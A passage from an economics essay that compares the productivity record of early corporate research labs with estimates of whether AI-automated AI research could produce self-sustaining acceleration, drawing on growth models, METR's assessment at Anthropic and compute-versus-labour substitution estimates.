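The labs also probably did not cause most of the increase. Field names two other causes of the productivity gains of the 1930s, the completion of the switch to electric power in factories and the building of public works such as highways, bridges and dams. Railways, which still held more than a quarter of the country's private business capital in 1941, increased their productivity by 2.9% a year from 1929 to 1941, and a 1940 study attributed their gains mainly to better organisation. Bakker and colleagues found that manufacturing produced only about a quarter of private output between 1899 and 1941, and that sectors such as farming, food and construction sometimes contributed a lot to productivity growth. Electricity, the internal combustion engine,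 chemicals and communications, which Gordon calls the great inventions, accounted for just under 40% of that growth. The abstract of the published version, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), also describes growth as broadly based.

### Why more researchers need not mean faster growth

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. If that were right, a country that permanently had ten times as many researchers would grow ten times as fast for ever. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that nothing of the kind had happened, and proposed a different equation. In the notation that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use, it is:

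yearly improvement in technology = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *L* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress scales with effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much, perhaps because some duplicate one another's work.

The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *L*^λ / *A*^β. When β is above zero, the same number of researchers produces slower percentage growth as technology advances. One possible reason is that later researchers have more to learn before they can add anything. Fort and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that as knowledge accumulates, inventors make their first invention at a later age and work in larger teams.

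Growth stays steady only when the gain from added effort cancels the loss from added difficulty, which happens when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. In this model, the research staff therefore has to keep growing to sustain growth, however large it already is.

Suppose effort grows 6% a year and technology grows 2% a year, so that λ/β is one third. Now suppose the country permanently has ten times as much research effort as it otherwise would, still growing 6% a year. Technology eventually settles at about 2.15 times (the cube root of ten) the level it would otherwise have reached, and its growth returns to 2% a year. The one-time gain equals about 39 years of progress at the usual 2% rate.

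How sharply growth rises and how quickly it fades depend on λ and β separately. If λ is 1 and β is 3, growth jumps to 20% a year, then falls to about 4% after ten years and 2.7% after twenty. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, growth starts at about 6% and fades more slowly. In either case, people would see a boom in the first few years that they could easily mistake for the start of an endless acceleration.

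The example assumes that technology does not affect research effort, which is reasonable for university-trained chemists hired by firms. If better technology also increased research effort, as it would if AI systems did the research, the condition for acceleration would be easier to meet.

### How fast research productivity fell

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. For the whole American economy they used growth in total factor productivity. For particular fields they used direct measures of progress, such as crop yields, life expectancy and the number of transistors on a computer chip. They also looked at individual firms. They report that everywhere they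 looked, research effort had risen substantially and research productivity had fallen sharply.

The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year over roughly four decades.

The census data show a milder decline in research productivity for the economy as a whole. Fort and colleagues found that growth in sales per worker had stayed fairly flat since 1977 while firms' research spending tripled. By the measure Bloom and colleagues use, the decline was about two-thirds.

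Research productivity can fall quickly even when β is low, if the technology is advancing quickly. The chip industry is an example. Its research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little more than four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Density therefore grew about five times as fast as effort, which puts β at only about 0.2 if λ is 1.

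A lasting tenfold rise in research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2.15 if λ/β is one third, and by 100,000 if it is five, unless physical limits prevent that first. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so growth would slow if the number of researchers stayed fixed. But a chip maker would have much more reason to hire researchers if the ratio were five.

### Whether ideas are the problem

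Fort and colleagues dispute the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, objecting first to the method. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort and output growth, and assumed that ideas and output grow one for one. Under that assumption, anything else that holds back output, such as regulation or market structure, looks like a shortage of ideas. And because economists can choose a different β for each industry and period, the equation can fit almost any history.

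Fort and colleagues linked American patents to the census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They tested separately whether research still produced patents and whether patents were still associated with growth.

Patents per dollar of real research spending rose. When a given firm spent 1% more on research in the late 1970s, it tended to receive 0.26% more patents afterwards, and by the 2010s it tended to receive 0.48% more. Counts of heavily cited and breakthrough patents gave similar results. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. However, the part of firms' growth not explained by their own patents fell.

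I think this is good evidence that falling growth since the 1970s has causes outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about ideas, because a patent is a legal claim and companies have changed how eagerly they file them. In an earlier period, for example, AT&T patented nearly everything. Fort and colleagues try to account for this by using measures of quality and allowing for changes common to all firms. They acknowledge that many ideas are never patented, and that these could be both more important and harder to find. They also suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas than they used to, which would be a problem with research even if each firm's own patents showed no decline.

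The challenge also gives little support to the view that more research will bring runaway growth. Even with an elasticity of 0.48, doubling a firm's research spending would raise its patents by only about 40%. And if regulation or weak competition can stop a larger flow of ideas from speeding up economic growth, adding researchers would not remove that obstacle.

Another explanation for falling research productivity is that the average researcher has changed. Fort and colleagues cite a model by Ekerdt and Wu in which an expanding research sector draws in people who are less suited to research. Output per researcher then falls even if the work gets no harder, but only while the sector keeps expanding.

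### What the growth figures can hide

Growth might have slowed without the labs, so the lack of a runaway acceleration does not show that they achieved little. In the illustration with β at 3, growth would halve in about 17 years if research effort stopped increasing. If the real economy is similar, the labs' expansion may have kept growth near 2% a year until about 1970. This possibility rests on the model, because nobody can observe how America would have grown if it had stopped adding researchers in 1929.

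Productivity statistics also miss much of the value of new goods, such as the nylon that Du Pont's chemists invented in the 1930s and the television that Philo Farnsworth developed with money from investors. Statisticians can count how many radios a factory makes per worker, but they have no good way to measure how much better off people are when they can buy a television for the first time. Penicillin, which American firms learned to mass-produce during the war, did far more for health than for measured output. If the statistics missed more of this value over time, progress could have sped up without appearing in them. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in physical measures, such as transistor counts and crop yields, which don't depend on price indexes.

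Comparing all R&D with private productivity counts weapons research as part of the effort, but a better missile does not help a private firm produce more. Some defence research had civilian uses, including the jet engine and much of early computing, but counting all of it still makes the research that could have raised productivity look less effective than it was. Leaving out the value of new goods distorts the comparison in the same direction.

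Gains can also arrive late. Field argues that researchers and engineers in the 1930s developed techniques that industry used only after the war, and that this explains much of the growth of the 1950s and 1960s. That is plausible, and it means that output in 1936 is a poor measure of what the labs achieved in 1935. But a delay only postpones gains. If research took about twenty years to pay off, the great expansion of research in the 1950s should have brought unusually fast productivity growth in the 1970s. Instead, growth fell to 0.16% a year between 1972 and 1979, according to Gordon's older figures, which Field reproduces.

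Ashish Arora and co-authors link the slowdown after 1970 partly to the decline of the big corporate labs. They argue that universities took over more of the science and small companies more of the invention, and that neither could apply as many kinds of expertise to a commercial problem as a large lab had. If so, part of the fall in research productivity came from worse organisation, and β is lower than it appears.

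Large firms came to play a smaller part in industrial research. Works in Progress reports that companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, won 41% of *R&D* magazine's annual innovation awards in 1971 and 6% in 2006. The share of industry's scientists working at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees rose from about 7% in 1971 to 32% in 2004.

But the timing is a problem for this explanation. Productivity growth had already slumped by 1975, when the large firms' share of the awards was still 47%, higher than in 1971. Knott and Vinokurova also found no fall in the number of labs between 1975 and 1997, although a lab can stay open and do less ambitious work. The decline of corporate research may help explain why growth stayed low for so long, but it seems to have come too late to start the slump.

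## Whether research sped up further research

In a feedback loop, a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. For example, steelmakers use steel tools, and farmers sow seed from last year's best plants. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have loops like this and that AI has had them for a long time, so finding one doesn't tell us whether progress will get faster.

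Suppose a firm spends a dollar on research, and the profits add 30 cents to its next research budget. Those 30 cents bring in 9 cents, which bring in 2.7 cents, and so on, so the original dollar eventually pays for about $1.43 of research. For the budget to keep growing without outside money, each dollar spent would have to add more than a dollar to the next research budget. Even then, progress might not speed up, because each discovery could cost more than the last.

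### Profits, instruments and new fields

Du Pont's nylon is a good example of profits paying for a larger laboratory. In 1928 the company hired the chemist Wallace Carothers to do fundamental research, and he chose to study how small molecules join into long chains. His group made nylon in 1935, and nylon stockings went on sale across America in 1940. Nylon became the most profitable product in the company's history. After the war Du Pont greatly expanded its research, partly in the hope of finding more products like it. The company brought out other successful fibres, including Orlon and Dacron (whose American rights it had bought from a British firm), but none earned as much as nylon. Twelve years passed between hiring Carothers and selling stockings nationwide, so even when research earned profits that paid for more research, the process was slow.

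Research could also produce instruments for more research. By 1910 William Coolidge of General Electric had found a way to draw tungsten, a brittle metal, into fine wire for lamp filaments. In 1913 he put a heated tungsten filament into a new kind of X-ray tube. Older tubes needed traces of gas and behaved unpredictably, but Coolidge's gave a steady beam that the operator could adjust. By 1917 a colleague was using X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged in powdered metals. Similarly, telephone companies wanted vacuum tubes to amplify long-distance calls, and laboratories then used them to detect electrical signals that had been too faint to measure.

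The transistor, invented at Bell Labs in 1947, led to the old labs' closest equivalent of the AI loop, in which the product of research helps with the next round of the same research. Manufacturers built computers out of transistors, and engineers used those computers to design chips with more transistors. Yet Bloom and colleagues found that chip makers needed ever more researchers just to keep density growing at its usual rate. The loop probably helped to sustain that rate for four decades, but chips did not improve faster and faster.

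Some findings opened new fields. The chemist Irving Langmuir joined General Electric in 1909 and studied why lamp bulbs turned black inside. He found that tungsten was evaporating from the filament and that filling the bulb with an inert gas slowed the evaporation, which gave the company a better lamp. His work on hot filaments also led him to show that gases can cling to a surface in a layer one molecule thick. This discovery helped found modern surface chemistry and won him the Nobel Prize in 1932. But most of surface chemistry has little to do with lamps, and much of the benefit went to people who studied catalysts and lubricants, most of whom worked outside General Electric.

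The historical figures already include the help that researchers got from better instruments and new fields. Economists estimate β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, from the research effort behind past progress. The researchers they count had X-ray tubes, later computers, and new fields that others had opened. A β above zero therefore means that improvements became harder to find even with this help. Profits are separate, because economists count money that pays for a larger lab as more research effort.

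None of these loops could produce more researchers. General Electric could make as many X-ray tubes as customers would pay for, but like Du Pont, it still had to hire university-trained researchers. An AI developer can add to its research staff by running more copies of its model.

### How strong the AI loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues extend the equation for the old labs by adding a second route from better technology to more research. Better algorithms raise an AI system's capability, and a more capable system finds more improvements to the algorithms. Progress in algorithmic efficiency keeps getting faster, with people and computing power fixed, if

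(elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency) + (elasticity of new improvements to AI capability × elasticity of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

In the old labs' equation, new improvements were proportional to *A*^(1−β), so the elasticity before the plus sign is 1 − β. Substituting this and cancelling the ones leaves a simpler condition:

strength of the AI loop > β

The strength of the AI loop is the product in the second pair of brackets. A weak loop is enough if β is 0.2, roughly the figure for computer chips, but the loop has to be fifteen times as strong if β is 3, as in the earlier illustration for the whole economy.

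Suppose β is 1 and the AI loop has a strength of 0.6. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by about 24%. Without the loop, the growth rate would have halved, so AI helps a lot, but progress still slows. If the loop's strength is 1.2, the growth rate instead rises by about 15% with every doubling. If the first doubling then takes six months, the next takes just over five, and under the formula infinitely many doublings would take slightly less than four years.

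Nothing can keep doubling forever, so the loop would have to weaken eventually. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of model training than others, which could produce a growth spurt that stops early. For example, AI might speed up the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already gets half the possible work out of a chip, its speed can at most double. After that, the pace would again depend on the parts of training where AI helps less.

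Full automation of AI research is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow because improvements get harder to find too quickly. It could also keep humans in some roles and see progress accelerate for a while. I. J. Good assumed that the feedback loop would be strong enough when he argued for an intelligence explosion.

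### Fifteen per cent against nine

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. They then need three quantities.

- The return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1.
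- The effect of efficiency on capability. Judging by how scores rise with training computation, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index, and doubling it adds about 4.5.
- The effect of capability on research. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they work out how large it would have to be.

For acceleration to be self-sustaining, each extra point on the index has to add as much to research as about 15% more people and equipment would (1 divided by 6.5). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

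They estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's technical staff reported that another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To meet the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

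The fourfold figure is the least certain number in this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety group Redwood Research, interprets "fourfold" to mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It calls that very unlikely.

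Some harder evidence suggests that the gain is large. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in earlier years. From this, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be (Kwa 2026). That assumption is generous for code that AI writes in bulk, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A doubling would reduce the 9% to about 4%.

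A smaller productivity gain would take the estimate further below the threshold. But the threshold could also be wrong, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but they cite a 2026 estimate that overall efficiency grows tenfold. With tenfold growth and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and an effect of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. The training computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, which would put the threshold at 18%.

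Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than algorithms improve, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If researchers' output doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each recent point added more than 17%. Nobody has published the data to check this, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Even if they are right that the loop is too weak today, that could change within a year.

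### If AI did all the research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all of AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Doubling software efficiency would then let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress would accelerate if doubling the research effort more than doubled efficiency. They test this condition by comparing recent growth in efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers who produced it.

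Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a compromise between two figures for language models. Training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, but some of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They conclude that software probably improved faster than the research workforce grew, which in their model is enough for acceleration.

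Their result is sensitive to the speed of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year. If efficiency doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, so the return to research is about 1.26 and progress accelerates. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the return is about 0.95 and progress slows. Across the confidence interval for training efficiency, the return ranges from about 0.5 to 1.5, so progress could fade quickly or accelerate strongly.

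Eth and Davidson also use the number of human researchers as their measure of effort. Those researchers had more computing power for experiments each year, which may account for some of the progress credited to them. In that case the true return on research effort is lower, and an AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than Eth and Davidson's model predicts. They see this as a real obstacle but think more efficient experiments could get around it.

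Software in general has improved unevenly. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many classes of algorithms, most unrelated to AI, in which close to half had seen essentially no efficiency gains for decades. Only about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Software can run out of improvements, though AI may have many more left to find.

Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Eth and Davidson less than their conclusions suggest, because the loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work. If all the work were automated, doubling efficiency would add about 4.5 points to the Epoch index and double the number of AI researchers. That is about 15% per point, which is at the threshold before counting any improvement in each researcher's ability. The loop could therefore be too weak while AI assists researchers but become strong enough once AI runs the whole process.

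### METR's measurement at Anthropic

While the Forethought estimate is about a future in which AI does all the research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers what had already happened at one company. Anthropic gave METR's staff access from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

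METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error, and when METR varied the method of analysis, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

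The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Another possibility it gives is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison across companies less trustworthy. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

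The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. Unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because their scores kept rising too quickly. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well. This refit is informal, but it is a reasonable reading of a graph with few points, and it still shows a substantial speed-up.

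METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If that is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR thinks other causes contributed in late 2025, but it is confident that training computation did not start growing faster.

If METR is right about training computation, algorithmic progress must have sped up more than total progress did. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that, across the industry, training computation grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. On those figures, algorithms, in the broad sense that includes better data, accounted for roughly 40% of progress. For total progress to run 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in computation, algorithmic progress would have to run about three times as fast, or twice as fast on METR's lower estimate of 1.4.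 This calculation applies industry-wide figures to one company, so it is only a rough guide.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

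Some evidence from Anthropic supports a figure near two. The company's public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. Anthropic's own central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it was more likely too high than too low. Both numbers come from data inside one company, so neither independently confirms the other.

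The exact figure matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI doubling the pace as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A doubled pace and a rising pace

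Research acceleration is self-sustaining if the pace keeps rising with no growth in people or computing power. A one-time doubling of the pace does not meet that definition. METR did not observe Anthropic under those conditions, because Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout. METR is confident only that training computation did not grow *faster* than before, so it could still have grown substantially.

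That growth matters a great deal in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. If Anthropic stopped adding staff and computers, AI would have to make up for all the lost growth before algorithms could improve any faster. A one-time doubling of research effort would make up for less than eight months of lost growth.

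A single change in how people work could also cause a single change of pace. By Amdahl's law, if coding agents did half of the work instantly, the work would go twice as fast and stay at that speed until AI learned to do more. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". AI may soon be able to do more, which would raise the pace again.

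*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considers what follows if the acceleration compounds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, makes a naive extrapolation that leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation shows how little time there might be, but it assumes that the acceleration compounds, which is the point in dispute. METR compared two periods and found one change of pace. To see compounding, it would need at least a third period with a further increase, and ideally slower growth in staff and computing power, to rule out the possibility that those caused the increase.

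Nothing in the old labs' record comes close to the speedup METR measured at Anthropic, where the pace of improvement on benchmarks roughly doubled within about a year, probably mostly because of AI. In the estimates by Bakker and colleagues, American productivity growth took about half a century to double, and most of the causes lay outside the labs. The old labs' strongest feedback loop was in computer chips, and even chips improved at a fairly steady pace for four decades. Some of the difference in speed arises because benchmark scores at one company are much easier to raise than the productivity of a national economy. But the AI loop needs only the skills that are useful for AI research, so it could keep strengthening even if the benchmarks are a poor guide to AI's value elsewhere.

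Whether the effect keeps strengthening depends on what runs short as research speeds up. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as saying that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the evidence Anthropic redacted includes the details about bottlenecks.

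## How to tell which input holds research back

Research needs people, equipment, materials and time, and a firm is usually short of all of them. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed the work most, and whose shortage limits the gain from adding anything else. People easily confuse it with an input that is merely necessary or expensive. A chemistry laboratory needs running water, but a second water main won't help it find a new dye. Even if a platinum crucible is the most expensive thing on the bench, a chemist who uses one at a time won't work faster with ten more.

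Cost is still a rough guide. A well-run firm moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys about the same amount of progress. An input's share of the budget then indicates how much a small increase in it would help. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, apply this reasoning to AI and guess that computing power takes 59–75% of a leading developer's research spending. If the share is two-thirds, 1% more computing power would add about 0.67% to research effort, and 1% more researchers would add about 0.33%. But this reasoning works only for small changes. We can't use it to predict what a thousand times as many researchers could do with the same computers, which is the kind of change automated AI research would bring.

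### Signs of a shortage

A historian can start by looking at what a firm bought when it had more money. Du Pont more than quadrupled its chemical and mechanical research staff during the First World War, so its managers presumably thought that more chemists would help. But firms can only buy what is for sale, so a company that lacks good ideas may hire more chemists instead.

Queues are another sign. Charles Reese judged the patented process in two weeks after it had waited years behind routine tests, so the missing input was a chemist's time. But queues can mislead too, because people inside a firm rarely pay to use a shared machine and will line up for it even to run experiments that are not worth much.

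It also helps to compare rivals that had different amounts of one input. In the late 1920s, the Middle Atlantic states relied more on big corporate labs than the East North Central states did, but patented at a similar rate per person, so a shortage of labs probably didn't limit the number of inventions. For AI, Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether progress comes mostly from the companies with the most computing power or from the same researchers repeatedly. But companies with a lot of computing power can also attract the best researchers.

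Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports an early sign of queues in AI research. In March 2024 its interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power for experiments grew at its usual rate. This would provide 900 times as much labour. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. The researchers guessed, with great uncertainty, that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

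The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own networks, and the answers are old for this field. The interviewees said that small experiments mainly required coding time. AI has since taken over most of the coding. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If coding no longer delays small experiments, computing power may limit research more now than it did at the time of the interviews.

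### The elasticity of substitution

Whether 900 times the labour brings twice the progress or twenty times depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one research input can replace another. The standard formula for two inputs is

research effort = [γ × *E*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × *N*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*E* is the number of experiments, *N* is the number of researchers, and γ (gamma) is the weight on experiments, between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *E*^γ × *N*^(1−γ).

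Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and the number of experiments stays at 1 while the number of researchers grows without limit. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 / (0.5/*E* + 0.5/*N*). The researchers' term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, which leaves 1/0.5, so research effort can at most double. If σ is 0.8, the inner exponent is −1/4 and the outer one is −4, so the limit is 0.5^(−4), or 16. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

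| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 900 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | no ceiling |

If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, the guesses in the Forethought interviews correspond to elasticities between 0.5 and just over 0.9. The table also shows why ordinary business records may not be enough to determine the elasticity. With ten times the researchers, an elasticity of 0.8 gives almost the same result as an elasticity of 1. The results differ enormously only at scales no company has reached.

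The ceilings also depend on the weights. If experiments have a weight of two-thirds, in line with computing power's share of the budget, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 when σ is 0.5, and from 16 to about 5 when σ is 0.8.

An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling but isn't enough for self-sustaining acceleration. With a weight of two-thirds on experiments, a developer would need eight times as many AI researchers to double its research effort. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of the return to research by three. Chan and colleagues give the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI, and dividing by three lowers them to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, well short of the 1 that acceleration requires. An elasticity below 1 is worse for acceleration, because the AI loop weakens as researchers multiply and research effort approaches its ceiling.

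### Four AI companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they compared the price of labour relative to computing power with how much computing power the company used per employee. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using far more of it per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes.

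Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor is 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. At that elasticity, extra researchers would always add to progress, however scarce computing power was.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so a fixed amount of computing power allows fewer experiments as those runs grow. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values aren't possible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

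Both answers are consistent with the growth in computing's share of research spending over the decade. In the baseline version, computing power became cheap and companies used it in place of people. In the alternative, frontier-size experiments became more expensive relative to people, and companies paid for them anyway because their researchers could not do without them.

There is some evidence against the baseline. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed drastically. But the alternative rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They calculate the number of frontier-size experiments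 by dividing research computing by training computing, so their assumption keeps that number constant. This makes it very hard to learn how companies respond when experiments become more expensive. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The one-to-three ratio of experiments to training runs is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Some of the gap may come from different definitions. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity doesn't change, but it does if the ratio drifted over the decade.

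Other inputs to the estimate are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The baseline estimate fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. That may matter little in practice, since with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 would be more than 250-fold.

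Better records for the same four companies would be of limited help, because computing power, headcount and training runs grew together, making it hard to separate their effects. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have got most of what they can from theory and messy historical data, and that experiments would now teach them more. One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover. Random assignment would remove the link between computing power and talent that makes comparisons between rival companies unreliable.

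They also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, a developer that can learn as much from a run one-thousandth the size of a frontier run as from the full-size run gets a thousand times as many useful experiments from the same chips. A fixed advantage of this kind raises the ceiling once, and the ceiling would keep rising only if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

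Opinions differ on how far that can go. One researcher Forethought interviewed noted that some techniques fail on small models but work on large ones. Training on human feedback, for instance, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. Chan and colleagues reply that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might find better ways to do it. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed.

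Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to answer every question. Checking whether an algorithm works at the frontier takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

AI researchers are easier to experiment on than people, because an experimenter can start the same system again with a different budget. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment built for this, in which an AI agent pays from a budget whenever it generates data, trains a model or evaluates one. When the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. The experimenter can then change only the budget and see how the results change. *TasteVal* (2026) instead fixes the budget at 40 hours on a single chip and has a separate agent write all the code, so that results depend mainly on research taste. Estimating the elasticity requires both kinds of test, because it depends on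 how much the same researcher gains from more computing and how much a better researcher achieves with the same computing. Tests this small can't show whether their results hold at the frontier, though, which is the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

### Weak links

The categories "researchers" and "experiments" each cover many tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same formula to all the tasks in the American economy, with an elasticity of 0.3, which means no task can easily make up for another. Its "weak links" are the tasks that still slow growth after machines have taken over the rest.

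Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, total output would rise by less than 2%. If it did the same for a third of all work by value, output would rise by less than a fifth. These figures assume that nothing else changes. The gains would be larger if the people AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks, as they do in calculations with Amdahl's law.

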